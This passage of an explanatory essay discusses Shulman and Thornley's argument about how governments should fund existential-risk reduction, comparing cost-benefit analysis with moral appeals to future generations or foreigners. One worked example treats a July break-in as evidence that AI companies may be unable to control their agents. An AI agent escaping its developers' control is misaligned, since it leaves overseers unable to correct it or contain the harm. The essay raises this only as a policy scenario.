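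However, two months after the break-in Trump was still calling the danger a hoax. The response to Covid-19 is more discouraging. Shulman and Thornley report that the United States spent about $3 billion on biosecurity in 2019, and that funding to prevent future pandemics has not risen much since, despite more than 1.2 million confirmed American deaths. Congress dropped a proposed $2.7 billion for pandemic prevention when it turned a larger spending bill into the Inflation Reduction Act.

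Mythos may have had more effect on policy because the threat was still growing and the next step, opening talks, cost almost nothing. Preparing for a pandemic, by contrast, means paying for vaccines and laboratories year after year.

How much an incident should change someone's mind depends on what they believed beforehand. Suppose an official thinks there is a 10 percent chance that AI companies can't control their agents, and that a break-in like the one in July is five times as likely if they can't. After the break-in, the official should raise the estimate to about 36 percent. An official who started at 0.1 percent should raise it only to about 0.5 percent. Arguments made years earlier may therefore affect how officials respond to an incident, even if they seemed to persuade nobody at the time.

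Waiting for incidents is also dangerous. An incident would have to be serious enough to alarm a government and mild enough to leave time to act, and the worst failure might come without a milder one first.

### Which appeals work?

Campaigners can ask a government to protect its own living citizens, everyone alive, or future generations as well. Shulman and Thornley think governments can act on the appeal to protect their own citizens, but not on a strong version of the appeal to protect future generations. If preventing the loss of all future generations mattered overwhelmingly, a government might have to pay researchers large salaries to give up slightly risky work, build sealed underground colonies, or cut pensions and medical care to fund tiny reductions in risk. They call such a policy "democratically unacceptable" because a government that tried it would lose most of its support. Under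 a policy based on cost-benefit analysis, by contrast, people would pay roughly what their own safety is worth to them.

Toby Ord, the philosopher whose risk estimates the paper uses, disagreed with much of it after a version was posted for discussion in March 2023. He thought that cost-benefit arguments persuade civil servants who have to apply official tests, but have little effect on voters or politicians, many of whom find the method boring or even repellent. He believed moral concern for the future can be popular and motivating. He also argued that elected leaders may persuade the public to support new goals, as they did in ending slavery. In his view, hardly anyone who cares about future generations proposes the extreme policies.

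Britain's record gives Ord some support. He pointed out that Britain has about a fifth as many people as the United States and values each life saved at about a fifth as much, so a national cost-benefit test would value the same reduction in risk at only about a twenty-fifth as much for Britain. Yet Britain spends far more per head on its AI safety institute than the United States does. Something else must have moved the British government, though it may have been the hope of prestige or investment rather than a moral appeal.

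Part of the disagreement is only apparent, because Thornley and Shulman want cost-benefit analysis to set how much a government spends but accept that moral arguments can help win support for that spending. They also want governments to count what citizens are willing to pay for moral reasons. If Americans gave an average of $5 a year to improve humanity's long-term prospects, the total would be $1.65 billion a year.

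Most of the evidence that moral appeals move people comes from surveys. In one that Shulman and Thornley cite, the share of respondents who judged extinction uniquely bad, compared with a disaster that left some survivors, rose from 23 to 50 percent when they were asked to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77 percent when they were asked to imagine a future much better than the present. These answers are weak evidence that people would accept higher taxes.

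A moral appeal doesn't have to be cosmopolitan. Ord mentions the conservative idea of a partnership between generations, in which each inherits something from the last and must pass it on. A nationalist could feel that duty toward a single country. geoffreymiller appealed to faith and family when he asked American conservatives to oppose superintelligence.

Governments are harder to persuade with appeals on behalf of foreigners, and foreign aid gives a rough idea of how much such appeals might achieve. Most rich countries give less than the United Nations' target of 0.7 percent of national income. On the earlier assumptions (incomes of $80,000 and $2,000, and one poor foreigner for every compatriot), a government that gave exactly 0.7 percent would be acting as if w were about 0.03, or about 0.06 if half of each dollar never reached the recipients.

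A weight that low could still decide a close case. The six-month delay in the first example needed a w of only 0.018, but the $1 trillion safety measure needed 0.12, and slowing down alone needed about 0.35 even when the government counted third countries. Aid is an imperfect guide to w, because governments also give it to gain influence, and voters who resent sending money abroad may still object to a policy that could kill people there.
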